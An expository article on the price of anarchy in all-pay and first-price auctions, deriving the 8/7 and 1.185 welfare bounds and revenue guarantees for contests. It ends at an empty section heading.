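# The price of anarchy of mixed equilibria in all-pay and item-bidding combinatorial auctions

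## Auctions, mixed equilibria and the measure of efficiency loss

The price of anarchy of an auction format measures how much value can be lost through self-interested bidding. It is the worst-case ratio of the greatest total value the bidders could have obtained to the total value they obtain on average. In some formats, such as all-pay auctions, where even the losers pay, the only stable way to bid is to randomise, so an item sometimes goes to a bidder who values it less than a rival does. Selling several items at once adds a second difficulty, because bidders care about bundles but bid on each item separately.

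### Bids, payments and three auction rules

There are n bidders and m items. Bidder i has a *valuation* v_i, a function that assigns to each set S of items the amount of money v_i(S) it is worth to her. The empty set is worth nothing, and adding an item to a set never lowers its value. Since v_i depends only on the set she gets, this definition also assumes that she doesn't care who gets the other items, as *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) states explicitly.

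A *bid* is a non-negative amount of money. The rules of the auction turn the bids into an *allocation*, which splits the items into sets X_1, …, X_n, one per bidder, and into *payments* p_1, …, p_n. Bidder i's *utility* is then

u_i = v_i(X_i) − p_i.

Economists call this form quasilinear: money enters as a plain subtraction, so a euro counts the same however much the bidder has already spent. Bidders also know one another's valuations. (When they know only the probabilities of their rivals' valuations, the matching notion of equilibrium is the Bayes-Nash equilibrium.)

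For a single item, the three rules that matter most all give the item to the highest bidder. They differ in who pays what:

- In an *all-pay auction* every bidder pays her own bid, whether she wins or not.
- In a *first-price auction* the winner pays her own bid and the losers pay nothing.
- In a *second-price auction* the winner pays the second-highest bid and the losers pay nothing.

Suppose Bob values the item at 10 and bids 6, while Alice values it at 7 and bids 4.

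| Rule | Bob pays | Alice pays | Bob's utility | Alice's utility | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay | 6 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 10 |
| First-price | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Second-price | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

Sensible bids differ under the three rules. In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid. In a first-price auction it guarantees a utility of zero, so bidders bid less than their values, and how much less depends on the competition. In an all-pay auction, a bidder must also consider that she pays her bid even if she loses. Economists therefore use the all-pay auction to model contests in which the bid stands for effort and the losers do not get their effort back. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, list lobbying, research races, political campaigns and job promotions as examples. A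 high value can also stand for ability in these models, since a contestant who finds effort easier behaves exactly like one who wants the prize more.

### Separate bids for several items

With several items, a bidder could name a price for every possible bundle, but m items form 2^m bundles, which is more than a million for 20 items. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016) note in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* that sellers commonly sell each item separately instead, so each bidder submits only m numbers. In this format, called *item bidding* or a *simultaneous auction*, bidder i submits a bid b_ij for each item j, and the outcome for item j depends only on the bids for that item. Under the all-pay rule, she pays the sum of all her bids, b_i1 + … + b_im, including those on items she loses.

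Submitting only one bid per item limits what bidders can express. Consider a bidder who bids 5 on each of two items. She might value each item at 5 and the pair at 10, she might need both and value the pair at 10 but either item alone at nothing, or she might need only one and value either item or the pair at 5. The auction receives the same two bids in all three cases and must treat them alike. If the bidder who needs both wins only one, she pays 5, or 10 under the all-pay rule, for an item she can't use. If the bidder who needs only one wins both, she pays 10 for a value of 5.

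Auction theorists call the first of these risks the exposure problem. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018) describes such a bidder as having "no vocabulary" for her preferences. The risk also affects bidding. *Non-Price Equilibria in Markets of Discrete Goods* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2011) studies first-price item auctions between an "AND" bidder, who wants both items or nothing, and an "OR" bidder, who wants either one. Suppose the pair is worth 10 to the AND bidder and a single item is worth 8 to the OR bidder. Total value is highest when the AND bidder gets both items. But to be sure of winning them, she would have to bid about 8 on each, 16 in total, more than the pair is worth to her. If she withdraws, the OR bidder can lower his bid to almost nothing, and then she wants to bid again. No fixed bids are stable in this example, or in any other where the AND bidder's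 value is less than twice the OR bidder's.

### Four classes of valuations

How badly item bidding performs depends on how the items interact in the bidders' valuations. Items are *complements* when a bundle is worth more than its parts separately, like the AND bidder's pair, and *substitutes* when it is worth less. Most of the known guarantees rule out complements, to different degrees. The four standard classes, for all sets S and T of items, are these:

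- *Additive*: v(S) is the sum of the values v({j}) of the single items j in S.
- *Submodular*: v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T). Equivalently, an extra item adds no more value to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it.
- *XOS*, or *fractionally subadditive*: there are additive valuations ξ_1, ξ_2, …, ξ_K such that v(S) is the largest of the numbers ξ_k(S).
- *Subadditive*: v(S ∪ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T).

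Three interchangeable items are enough to tell the classes apart. The XOS and subadditive examples in the following table come from Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan.

| Value of one item | Value of two | Value of three | Added by each item in turn | Smallest class that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2, 2, 2 | Additive |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2, 1, 1 | Submodular |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2, 0, 1 | XOS |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2, 1, 2 | Subadditive |
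| 2 | 5 | 8 | 2, 3, 3 | None (complements) |

When items are interchangeable, submodularity means that the numbers in the fourth column never rise. The values 2, 2, 3 are not submodular, because the third item adds more than the second. They are still XOS, because they are the maximum of four additive valuations: three that each put 2 on a different item and 0 on the others, and one that puts 1 on every item. This maximum is 2 for a single item, 2 for a pair and 3 for all three.

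The values 2, 3, 5 are subadditive, since 2 + 2 ≥ 3 and 2 + 3 ≥ 5, but they are not XOS. If they were, some additive valuation in the list would give 5 to the full set. Its two largest entries would then add up to at least two thirds of 5, about 3.33, which exceeds the value 3 of a pair. Lehmann and colleagues observe that the example also has a hidden complementarity. Once a bidder holds one item, each of the other two adds 1 on its own, but together they add 3.

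Each class contains the one before it, and the containment is strict:

additive ⊂ submodular ⊂ XOS ⊂ subadditive.

The step from submodular to XOS is the least obvious. Lehmann and colleagues prove it by putting the items in some order and recording how much value each adds to those before it. Each order gives an additive valuation, and the maximum over all orders equals the original function. If one, two and three items are worth 2, 3 and 4, the orders give the additive valuations (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2), whose maximum is 2 for any one item, 3 for any two and 4 for all three. XOS valuations appear often in proofs because the additive valuation that attains the maximum for a bundle assigns each item in it a definite share of the bundle's value, so an argument can proceed item by item.

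Submodular valuations are also common in applications. For example, suppose a bidder buys broadcasting licences for overlapping regions and values a set of licences by the number of people it covers. Her valuation is submodular because a new licence reaches fewer new people the more licences she already holds.

### Why all-pay bidders randomise

A *pure Nash equilibrium* is a list of fixed bids b = (b_1, …, b_n) from which no bidder gains by changing her own. Writing b_−i for the bids of everyone except bidder i, the condition is that

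u_i(b) ≥ u_i(b_i′, b_−i)

for every bidder i and every alternative bid b_i′. With several items, b_i is the whole vector of her bids.

An all-pay auction for one item between two bidders with positive values has no pure equilibrium, because one bidder can always gain by changing her bid. If the bids differ, the higher bidder can lower hers by half the difference and still win while paying less. If the bids are equal, at least one bidder wins the tie with probability at most one half. By raising her bid slightly, she wins for certain, so her expected payoff rises by at least half her value minus the small increase in her bid. Her original bid does not affect this comparison because she pays it whether or not she wins.

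The argument holds for every tie-breaking rule. In a first-price auction, by contrast, Hassidim and colleagues show that the existence of a pure equilibrium can depend on how ties are broken. Suppose Alice and Bob, with values of 7 and 10, both bid 7. If ties go to Bob, this is a pure equilibrium. If ties go to Alice, no pure equilibrium exists, because Bob wants to bid above 7 by as little as possible and there is no smallest such bid. This problem is only technical, since if Bob bids 7.01, he can gain at most a cent by changing his bid. No such adjustment works for the all-pay auction. If the bids are close together, the loser can raise her bid slightly, win, and gain nearly her full value; if they are far apart, the winner can save money by bidding less.

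Bidders in an all-pay auction must therefore be unpredictable. In a *mixed Nash equilibrium* each bidder i draws her bids from a probability distribution B_i, independently of the other bidders, and no bidder can raise her expected utility by switching to other bids:

E[u_i(b)] ≥ E[u_i(b_i′, b_−i)].

In a mixed equilibrium, different bidders randomize independently, but one bidder's bids on different items may be correlated. For example, a bidder who wants just one of two substitutes has good reason to bid high on only one of them at a time. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* also allows correlation across bidders.

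The simplest mixed equilibrium arises when Alice also values the item at 10. Each bidder then picks a bid uniformly at random between 0 and 10. A bid of x wins with probability x/10, so it brings an expected value of 10 · x/10 = x and costs x. Every bid in the range therefore earns zero on average, and a bid above 10 makes a loss, so neither bidder can gain by changing strategy. Baye and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium for two bidders with equal values.

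Nash's existence theorem does not guarantee a mixed equilibrium in these auctions, because a bidder has a continuum of possible bids and her utility jumps at a tie. For first-price item auctions, Hassidim and colleagues use a theorem by Simon and Zame to show that, for any valuations, a mixed equilibrium exists under some tie-breaking rule, possibly a random one. *On the Efficiency of All-Pay Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang, 2018) relies on the same kind of result for simultaneous all-pay auctions.

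### Social welfare and the price of anarchy

The *social welfare* of an allocation is the sum of the bidders' values for what they receive, v_1(X_1) + … + v_n(X_n). Let O be an allocation that makes this sum as large as possible. The price of anarchy of an auction format is

PoA = max SW(O) / E[SW(X(b))],

where the maximum runs over all instances (any number of bidders and items, and any valuations from the class in question) and over all mixed equilibria of each instance. It is at least 1, and 1 means that no equilibrium loses anything.

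Suppose Bob and Alice compete in an all-pay auction for an item that Bob values at 10 and Alice values at 7. The equilibrium formulas of Baye and colleagues imply that Alice wins with probability 0.35. Expected welfare is therefore 0.65 · 10 + 0.35 · 7 = 8.95, against an optimum of 10, so the ratio is about 1.12. This instance proves a lower bound on the price of anarchy, but an upper bound has to hold for every equilibrium of every instance, including the many equilibria that nobody can write down explicitly.

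Payments do not appear in the formula because they only move money from the bidders to the seller, so they cancel if the seller's revenue counts as much as the bidders' utilities. In every row of the table of Alice's and Bob's bids under the three rules, the two utilities and the seller's revenue add up to 10, Bob's value for the item.

This accounting suits an auction in which the bids are money. It suits contests less well. Take again the equilibrium in which both bidders value the prize at 10. Each bids 5 on average, so the two together spend 10, as much as the prize is worth. Whoever wins, the prize goes to someone who values it at 10, and the ratio is exactly 1. If the bids are bribes, a regulator has pocketed the 10, and the measure is arguably right that nothing has disappeared. If they are months of lobbying that benefit nobody, the contest has burned up the entire value of the prize,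 and the price of anarchy does not register it. For contests, then, a low price of anarchy means that the prize tends to go to the contestant who values it most, and nothing more than that. (A different adjustment is common when bidders have limited budgets: *liquid welfare* caps each bidder's contribution at what she could pay.)

*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) explains that efficiency loss is measured as a ratio rather than a difference because of scale. Multiplying every value by 100 also multiplies the difference by 100, so no finite bound on the difference could hold for all auctions, but the ratio stays the same. Economists have objected that a ratio depends on where zero lies, even though adding a constant to everyone's payoff changes nobody's behaviour. Hartline replies that zero has a natural meaning in these settings, which is that nobody receives anything.

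Some authors put equilibrium welfare in the numerator, so the price of anarchy is at most 1 and larger values are better. Roughgarden and colleagues use this convention when they state that every equilibrium of a single-item first-price auction achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimal welfare. With optimal welfare in the numerator, the same guarantee is an upper bound of e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

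### From networks to item bidding

The measure comes from the study of computer networks. In *Worst-case equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed measuring the effectiveness of a simple network shared by selfish agents by the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum. They did not name the ratio in that paper's abstract, but they called it the price of anarchy in the abstract of the journal version (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009). Between the two versions, Roughgarden and Tardos applied the idea to traffic routing, where each driver picks the fastest road for herself.

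Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira (2008), in *Bayesian combinatorial auctions*, applied the price of anarchy to item bidding in separate second-price auctions, a setting inspired by eBay. They showed that with submodular bidders every Bayes-Nash equilibrium achieves at least half of the optimal welfare, a price of anarchy of at most 2. The 2016 journal version, which has the same title, extends the result to XOS bidders. Both results assume no overbidding, meaning that bidders do not bid more than the items are worth to them.

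Hassidim and colleagues then turned to first-price item auctions, where no such condition is necessary. They showed that inefficiency arises only from randomisation, since every pure equilibrium maximises social welfare, whatever the valuations. But pure equilibria often fail to exist, and they proved that mixed equilibria with XOS bidders lose at most half of the optimal welfare, a bound of 2 on the price of anarchy. Syrgkanis and Tardos obtained the same bound for simultaneous all-pay auctions, where competition for an item rules out the efficient pure equilibria. Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang lowered the all-pay bound to 1.82, while the worst known instances lose a factor of about 1.58.

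## The exact loss in the single-item all-pay auction

In the worst case, a single-item all-pay auction loses about 15.6% of the optimal welfare, so its price of anarchy is about 1.185. The worst case can be found exactly with calculus because Baye and colleagues described every equilibrium of the auction explicitly. For simultaneous all-pay auctions with XOS bidders, the price of anarchy is only known to lie between 1.58 and 1.82.

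### Two bidders

Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 1 and bidder 2 values it at 1/2. In equilibrium, bidder 1 draws her bid uniformly from the interval [0, 1/2]. Bidder 2 bids 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise draws his bid uniformly from the same interval.

To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose bidder 2 bids x. He wins with probability 2x, so the bid brings him an expected value of 2x · 1/2 = x and costs him x. He therefore earns zero from any bid in this range, including 0. If bidder 1 bids x, she wins when bidder 2 bids 0, which happens half the time, or when he bids a positive amount below x. Her chance of winning is therefore 1/2 + (1/2) · 2x = 1/2 + x, and after paying x she is left with 1/2, whatever x is. Bids above 1/2 are worse for both bidders, because a bid of 1/2 already wins for certain.

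Bidder 1 wins whenever bidder 2 bids 0, and she wins half of the remaining cases, so she gets the item with probability 3/4. Expected welfare is 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 1/2 = 7/8. The optimum is 1, so the ratio is 8/7, or about 1.143.

Each bidder's behaviour here depends on the other's value. Bidder 1 must bid so that bidder 2 is indifferent, and only bidder 2's value matters for this. She would bid uniformly on [0, 1/2] even if the item were worth 100 to her, but bidder 2 would then bid 0 with probability 99.5% instead of 50%.

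The same construction works if bidder 2's value is any number v between 0 and 1. Write G_i(x) for the probability that bidder i bids at most x. Then, for x between 0 and v,

G_1(x) = x/v and G_2(x) = 1 − v + x.

Bidder 2 earns v · x/v − x = 0 and bidder 1 earns (1 − v + x) − x = 1 − v at every bid in the interval. Bidder 2 bids 0 with probability 1 − v and wins half of the other cases, so he wins with probability v/2. Each time he wins, welfare falls short by 1 − v. Expected welfare is therefore

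1 − (1 − v) · v/2 = 1 − v/2 + v²/2.

The expected loss (1 − v) · v/2 is the welfare lost when bidder 2 wins, multiplied by the probability that he wins. It is small when v is close to 1, because the bidders' values are nearly equal, and when v is close to 0, because bidder 2 seldom wins. The loss is largest at v = 1/2, where it equals 1/8 of the optimal welfare. Since this is the only equilibrium for two bidders with different values, the price of anarchy for two bidders is exactly 8/7.

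### Who bids, and how many equilibria there are

With more than two bidders, the number of equilibria depends on which values are equal. Baye and colleagues distinguish the following cases, where the values are ordered so that v_1 ≥ v_2 ≥ … ≥ v_n and v_2 is positive.

| Highest values | Who ever bids above 0 | Number of equilibria | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two bidders share the highest value | Those two | One | None |
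| Three or more share the highest value | At least two of them | Infinitely many | None |
| v_1 > v_2 > v_3 | Bidders 1 and 2 | One | Yes |
| v_1 > v_2 = v_3 | Bidder 1 and at least one bidder with value v_2 | Infinitely many | Yes |

In all four cases, bids range from 0 to v_2, and bidders with values below v_2 always bid zero. Bidder 1 earns v_1 − v_2 and everybody else earns zero.

Suppose v_1 > v_2. No rival bids more than his own value, so bidder 1 can win for certain with a bid just above v_2, and she must earn at least v_1 − v_2. Her bids also reach down to zero. If she never bid below some positive amount s, her rivals would have no reason to bid between 0 and s, where they would always lose, and she could then lower her smallest bids without losing more often. Her bids close to zero must still earn her a positive amount, and in the limit they beat only rivals who bid exactly 0, so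 every rival bids 0 with positive probability. A bid of 0 earns a rival nothing, and all the bids he uses must give him the same expected payoff, so his expected payoff is zero.

Consider a bidder whose value w is below v_2, and suppose that his highest bid is s > 0. A bidder with value v_2 who bid s would win at least as often, because one of his rivals, the weaker bidder, never bids more than s. In equilibrium no bid earns the bidder with value v_2 a profit, so a bid of s wins with probability at most s/v_2 for either of them. Bidding s therefore gives the weaker bidder an expected value of at most w · s/v_2 before payment, which is less than the s he pays, so he is better off bidding 0.

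There are infinitely many equilibria because equally strong bidders can divide the bidding among themselves in different ways. Baye and colleagues give an example with three bidders who all value the item at 1. The first two bid on the whole interval [0, 1]. The third bids 0 with probability 1/2 and never bids between 0 and 1/4. Below 1/4, the first two bid according to the distribution function G(x) = 2x, and from 1/4 upwards all three use G(x) = √x. If one of the first two bids x below 1/4, he wins with probability 2x · 1/2 = x, so his expected winnings equal what he pays. The third bidder would win with probability only 4x² there, which is less than x, so he would lose money on average. Above 1/4, each bidder wins with probability √x · √x = x. Replacing 1/4 by any other number between 0 and 1 gives another equilibrium of the same kind. Earlier work had missed most of these equilibria.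 Arye Hillman had claimed that only two bidders take part when one strong bidder faces several equal rivals.

Welfare is lost only when a single bidder has the highest value. If two or more bidders share the highest value, only they make positive bids, and welfare is the same whichever of them wins.

### One strong bidder against many equal rivals

If v_1 > v_2 > v_3, only the two bidders with the highest values compete, and the bound of 8/7 applies however many others are present. In the remaining case, one bidder with value 1 faces several rivals with the same value v < 1, and Christodoulou and colleagues found the worst equilibrium.

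Two probabilities are the same in every equilibrium. Bidder 1 earns 1 − v with every bid x between 0 and v, so the chance that all her rivals bid less than x is 1 − v + x. At least one rival i bids over the whole interval and earns zero, so his chance of winning with a bid of x is x/v.

Bidder 1's expected payoff is her probability of winning, P_1, minus her average bid. It equals 1 − v, and therefore

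P_1 = 1 − v + E[b_1].

Welfare is v + (1 − v)P_1, so the worst equilibrium is the one in which bidder 1 bids least on average. How low can her bids be? Rival i beats everyone with a bid of x when bidder 1 and all the other rivals bid less, so

G_1(x) · (the chance that the other rivals all bid less than x) = x/v.

The chance in brackets is at least 1 − v + x, because that is the chance that all the rivals, including i, bid less than x. This gives

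G_1(x) ≤ x / (v(1 − v + x)).

The average of a non-negative bid is the integral of the probability that it exceeds x, which here means

E[b_1] = ∫₀^v (1 − G_1(x)) dx ≥ v − 1 + ((1 − v)/v) · ln(1/(1 − v)).

Adding 1 − v leaves P_1 ≥ ((1 − v)/v) · ln(1/(1 − v)), and expected welfare is at least

T(v) = v + ((1 − v)²/v) · ln(1/(1 − v)).

This function is smallest at v ≈ 0.569, where it is about 0.844. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 1/0.844 ≈ 1.185. Christodoulou and colleagues write that T is about 1.185 at this point, but they mean its reciprocal. In the limiting worst case, bidder 1 wins with probability 0.637, and welfare is 0.431 lower when bidder 1 loses.

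To show that the bound is tight, they let all n − 1 rivals bid in the same way:

- Each rival uses G_i(x) = (1 − v + x)^(1/(n−1)).
- Bidder 1 uses G_1(x) = x / (v(1 − v + x)^((n−2)/(n−1))).

Multiplying the n − 1 rivals' functions gives 1 − v + x, so bidder 1 earns 1 − v at every bid in the interval. Multiplying bidder 1's function by those of n − 2 rivals gives x/v, so each rival earns zero. The bids are therefore in equilibrium. As n grows, the exponent (n−2)/(n−1) approaches 1, G_1 approaches the upper limit derived above, and welfare approaches T(v). No auction with finitely many bidders reaches 1.185.

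In these equilibria, with 100 rivals and v = 0.569, each rival makes a positive bid only about 0.8% of the time. The probability that all 100 bid 0 is about 43%, exactly the same as for a single rival with the same value.

### Why more rivals make the loss worse

Extra competition makes bidder 1, the strongest bidder, less likely to win because it changes how she bids. The highest rival bid has the same distribution, 1 − v + x, whether she has one rival or a hundred.

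A rival who bids x must win with probability exactly x/v. If he is the only rival, this probability depends only on bidder 1's bids. If there are others, they sometimes outbid him too, so bidder 1's bids must be lower, or the rival would lose money by taking part. Bidder 1 is no worse off bidding less, because she is indifferent between all bids in the interval, where lower payments offset the lower chance of winning. Welfare still falls, because payments don't count towards it and the item goes more often to a bidder who values it less.

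The following table shows the effect for v = 1/2 when all the rivals bid in the same way.

| Number of rivals | Bidder 1's average bid | Chance that bidder 1 wins | Expected welfare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 1.143 |
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.724 | 0.862 | 1.160 |
| 3 | 0.214 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 1.167 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.850 | 1.177 |
| Limit | 0.193 | 0.693 | 0.847 | 1.181 |

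Most of the extra loss comes from the second and third rivals. As the number of rivals grows, bidder 1's chance of winning approaches ln 2. The last ratio is slightly below 1.185 because v = 1/2 gives the worst ratio only when there is a single rival.

Adding rivals doesn't necessarily lower welfare, however. With two rivals of value 1/2, there is also an equilibrium in which one of them always bids 0, and welfare is again 7/8. Baye and colleagues prove that among all equilibria for given values, bidder 1's average bid is highest when only one rival is active and lowest when all the equal rivals use the same strategy. For two rivals of value 1/2, welfare therefore lies between 0.862 and 0.875, depending on the equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is computed from the lower number.

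The bound of 1.185 also depends on exact ties among the rivals. If their values are 0.5 and 0.49 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, the weaker one drops out, the equilibrium is unique, and the ratio returns to 8/7. So if no two bidders have exactly the same value, 8/7 is the right bound for any number of bidders. The larger bound is still relevant, because a rival with a value of 0.49 who bid as if his value were 0.5 would lose at most 0.01, and bidders who only approximately optimise could easily behave this way.

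Baye and colleagues apply their results to lobbying. Several firms compete for a monopoly, a consumer organisation lobbies against all of them, and the regulator decides in favour of whoever lobbies hardest. A winning firm gets the monopoly profit. The consumers are the strong bidder because winning saves them both that amount and the deadweight loss, which is the harm a monopoly does to consumers beyond what it earns. Suppose the profit and the deadweight loss are each 5 million, so winning is worth 10 million to the consumers and 5 million to each firm. If one firm lobbies, the expected deadweight loss is a quarter of 5 million, or 1.25 million. If very many firms lobby in the same way, it rises to about 1.53 million.

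If all the lobbying expenditure is waste, the expected total waste is 5 million in every equilibrium, because spending falls by as much as the deadweight loss rises. If some of the expenditure is only a transfer, society is better off with fewer firms lobbying.

### Why the first-price auction loses nothing

In a single-item first-price auction with known values, mixed equilibria are always efficient. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (Christodoulou, Kovács, Sgouritsa and Tang, 2013) proves this by comparing the lowest bids of two bidders with different values. If both bidders earned a positive amount, their lowest bids would have to be equal, and each would almost never win with a bid near that level. Such bids would therefore earn almost nothing, but in equilibrium they must earn as much as the bidder's other bids.

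*Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) gives a shorter proof. Let p be the lowest price at which the item ever sells, and suppose that p is below the second-highest value v_2. Of the sales at prices just above p, one of the two bidders with the highest values wins at most half. If she raises all her bids in this range to slightly above it, she wins every such sale. She gains nearly v_2 − p or more on each newly won sale and pays only slightly more on those she was already winning. This change is profitable, so in equilibrium the price must always be at least v_2.

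So only a bidder with the highest value can win. Anyone else who won at a price above his value would prefer to bid 0. The only other possibility is that a bidder with value v_2 wins at exactly v_2, but then bidder 1 would bid slightly more and take the item. Feldman and colleagues show that the argument allows some correlation between the bids.

The step in which a bidder raises her low bids fails in an all-pay auction. In the example with values 1 and 1/2, suppose bidder 2 bids 0.1 instead of 0. He then wins with probability 0.2, which is worth 0.1 to him, but he pays 0.1 whether or not he wins, so he gains nothing. Under first-price rules he would pay only when he won, and the same change would earn him 0.2 · (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.08.

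This also explains how the losers' payments affect efficiency. In both auctions, bidder 1 bids only because bidder 2 might outbid him. In a first-price auction, bidder 2 pays nothing when he loses, so he is willing to bid even if he never wins. In an all-pay auction, he pays his bid whether or not he wins, so he will bid only if he wins often enough to recover what he spends. The item must therefore sometimes go to bidder 2, who values it less, because otherwise bidder 1 would face no competition.

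One can see the transition by letting the losers pay only a fraction α of their bids. Siegel (2010), in *Asymmetric Contests with Conditional Investments*, studies contests of this kind, in which part of each investment is lost in any case and only the winners pay the rest. For two bidders with values 1 and v, the two indifference conditions give

G_1(x) = αx / (v − (1 − α)x) and G_2(x) = (1 − v + αx) / (1 − (1 − α)x)

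for bids between 0 and v. With α = 1, these are the all-pay distributions. For v = 1/2, they lead to the following results.

| Share of their bids that losers pay | Chance that bidder 2 wins | Expected welfare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25.0% | 0.875 | 1.143 |
| 50% | 21.6% | 0.892 | 1.121 |
| 10% | 12.0% | 0.940 | 1.064 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 0.985 | 1.015 |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Bidder 1 earns 1/2 and bidder 2 earns zero in every row. As α falls, bidder 1's bids rise towards 1/2, and in the first-price auction she bids exactly 1/2 and always wins. The loss disappears slowly. Even if losers pay only a tenth of their bids, bidder 2 wins about half as often as under the full all-pay rule.

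### Many items with additive valuations

Selling several items at once changes nothing as long as the bidders' valuations are additive. Write v_ij for bidder i's value for item j. Her expected utility is then a sum over the items:

E[u_i] = Σ_j ( v_ij · Pr[i wins item j] − E[b_ij] ).

Bidders randomise independently of one another, so a bidder's chance of winning item j depends only on how each bidder bids on item j. A bidder may correlate her own bids across items, for instance by bidding high on all of them at once, but this affects neither her chance of winning any one item nor her average payment.

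In an equilibrium of the whole auction, the bids on each item must therefore form an equilibrium of the auction for that item alone. Otherwise some bidder could gain by changing only her bid on that item. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* uses this argument to show that simultaneous first-price auctions with additive bidders are efficient. The argument also works for the all-pay rule, because its payments add up across items too.

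The optimal allocation gives each item to the bidder who values it most. In equilibrium, each item yields at least 1/1.185 of that highest value in expectation, so expected total welfare is at least 1/1.185 of the optimum. This bound is tight for any number of items, because we can copy the worst-case single-item auction, keeping the same bidder values for each copy. The price of anarchy of simultaneous all-pay auctions with additive bidders is therefore 1.185, the same as for one item.

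Typical instances with several items lose a smaller share of the optimal welfare, because items for which several bidders share the highest value add welfare without adding loss. Suppose two bidders value the first item at 1 and 1/2, and both value the second item at 1. The optimum is 2 and expected welfare is 7/8 + 1, so the ratio is about 1.07.

If the items are substitutes, this separation fails, because the value of winning one item then depends on whether the bidder also wins the other.

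## Revenue and the highest bid in the single-item all-pay auction

Social welfare in a contest depends only on who gets the prize, but the organiser is usually more interested in the work the contestants put in. *Revenue*, the sum of all bids, measures their total work, and the *highest bid* measures the quality of the best entry. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that in every mixed equilibrium of the single-item all-pay auction, the expected revenue and the expected highest bid are both at least v_2/2, where v_2 is the second-highest value.

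### How a contest becomes an all-pay auction

Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011), in *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests*, use the following model. The prize is worth 1 to everyone. Contestant i has a skill v_i, which is the quality she produces per unit of effort, so an effort of e_i gives an entry of quality b_i = v_i · e_i. If she wins with probability x_i, her expected utility is x_i − e_i. Multiplying this by the constant v_i doesn't change which effort is best for her, and it gives

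v_i · x_i − b_i.

This is the expected utility of a bidder in an all-pay auction who values the item at v_i and bids b_i. Skill corresponds to the value and quality to the bid, so v_2 is the quality that the second most skilled contestant would deliver if her effort equaled the value of the prize.

Organisers may care about revenue or the highest bid, depending on the contest. A firm that runs a competition among its sales staff profits from every sale, so it cares about revenue. Netflix offered a million dollars for a recommendation algorithm that beat its own by 10%. Chawla and colleagues argue that in such contests the organiser benefits only from the best submission.

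### Why both are at least half of v_2

In every equilibrium, some bidder i with value v_2 bids over the whole interval from 0 to v_2 and earns zero in expectation. His rivals' highest bid is therefore at most x with probability x/v_2 for every x in that interval.

Let F(x) be the probability that the highest bid of all is at most x. For this to happen, bidder i's rivals must all bid at most x, and so must he. Since bidders randomise independently,

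F(x) = (x/v_2) · G_i(x) ≤ x/v_2,

where G_i(x) is the probability that bidder i himself bids at most x. Integrating 1 − F(x) then gives

E[highest bid] = ∫₀^{v_2} (1 − F(x)) dx ≥ ∫₀^{v_2} (1 − x/v_2) dx = v_2/2.

Revenue includes the highest bid, so it is at least v_2/2 too.

In other words, the highest bid among bidder i's rivals is uniform between 0 and v_2, so it already averages v_2/2.

### When the organiser gets only half

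If the strongest bidder faces many equal rivals who all bid in the same way, each rival bids 0 or close to it almost all the time. G_i(x) then approaches 1, and the expected highest bid falls toward its lower bound of v_2/2. This happens even if all bidders value the item equally. With n bidders who each value it at 1, the expected highest bid in the symmetric equilibrium is n/(2n − 1), which is 0.667 for two bidders and 0.526 for ten. Expected revenue is 1 for every n, because the bidders' expected payoffs are 0 and they therefore pay the full value of the item on average. As n grows, the share of expected revenue that comes from losing bids approaches one half.

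Revenue falls to v_2/2 only if one bidder is much stronger than the rest. Suppose she values the item at 1 and each rival values it at v. Her expected utility is 1 − v and everybody else's is zero, so

revenue = welfare − (1 − v).

For given values, the equilibrium with the lowest welfare therefore also has the lowest revenue. With infinitely many rivals who bid alike, welfare is T(v), the function behind the 1.185 bound, and revenue is

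2v − 1 + ((1 − v)²/v) · ln(1/(1 − v)).

For small v this is approximately v/2 + v²/3. Dividing by v gives 1/2 + v/3, which tends to 1/2 as v tends to 0. Christodoulou and colleagues prove tightness with this family of auctions, but a single weak rival is enough to prove it. With one rival, revenue is v(1 + v)/2 and the expected highest bid is v/2 + v²/6. The table below gives both as shares of v_2 = v.

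| v | Revenue, one rival | Revenue, many rivals | Highest bid, one rival | Highest bid, many rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.534 | 0.517 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.500 |

With one very weak rival, the strong bidder bids v/2 on average and the rival hardly ever bids, so the organiser collects little more than v/2.

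An organiser who knows the bidders' values can raise more revenue. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) showed that excluding the strongest bidder sometimes increases it, a result that Gale and Stegeman (1994) discuss in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*. Suppose Alice values the prize at 10, and Bob and Carol each value it at 2. If Alice competes against Bob, revenue is 1.2. If Bob competes against Carol, revenue is 2, but the prize goes to someone who values it at only 2. Gale and Stegeman instead propose a handicap under which Alice wins only if she outbids Bob by a margin of nearly 8. She adds the margin to every bid and wins as often as before, so revenue rises to nearly 9.2. This is almost the entire expected welfare, since the margin takes away nearly all of Alice's surplus.

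### Splitting the prize

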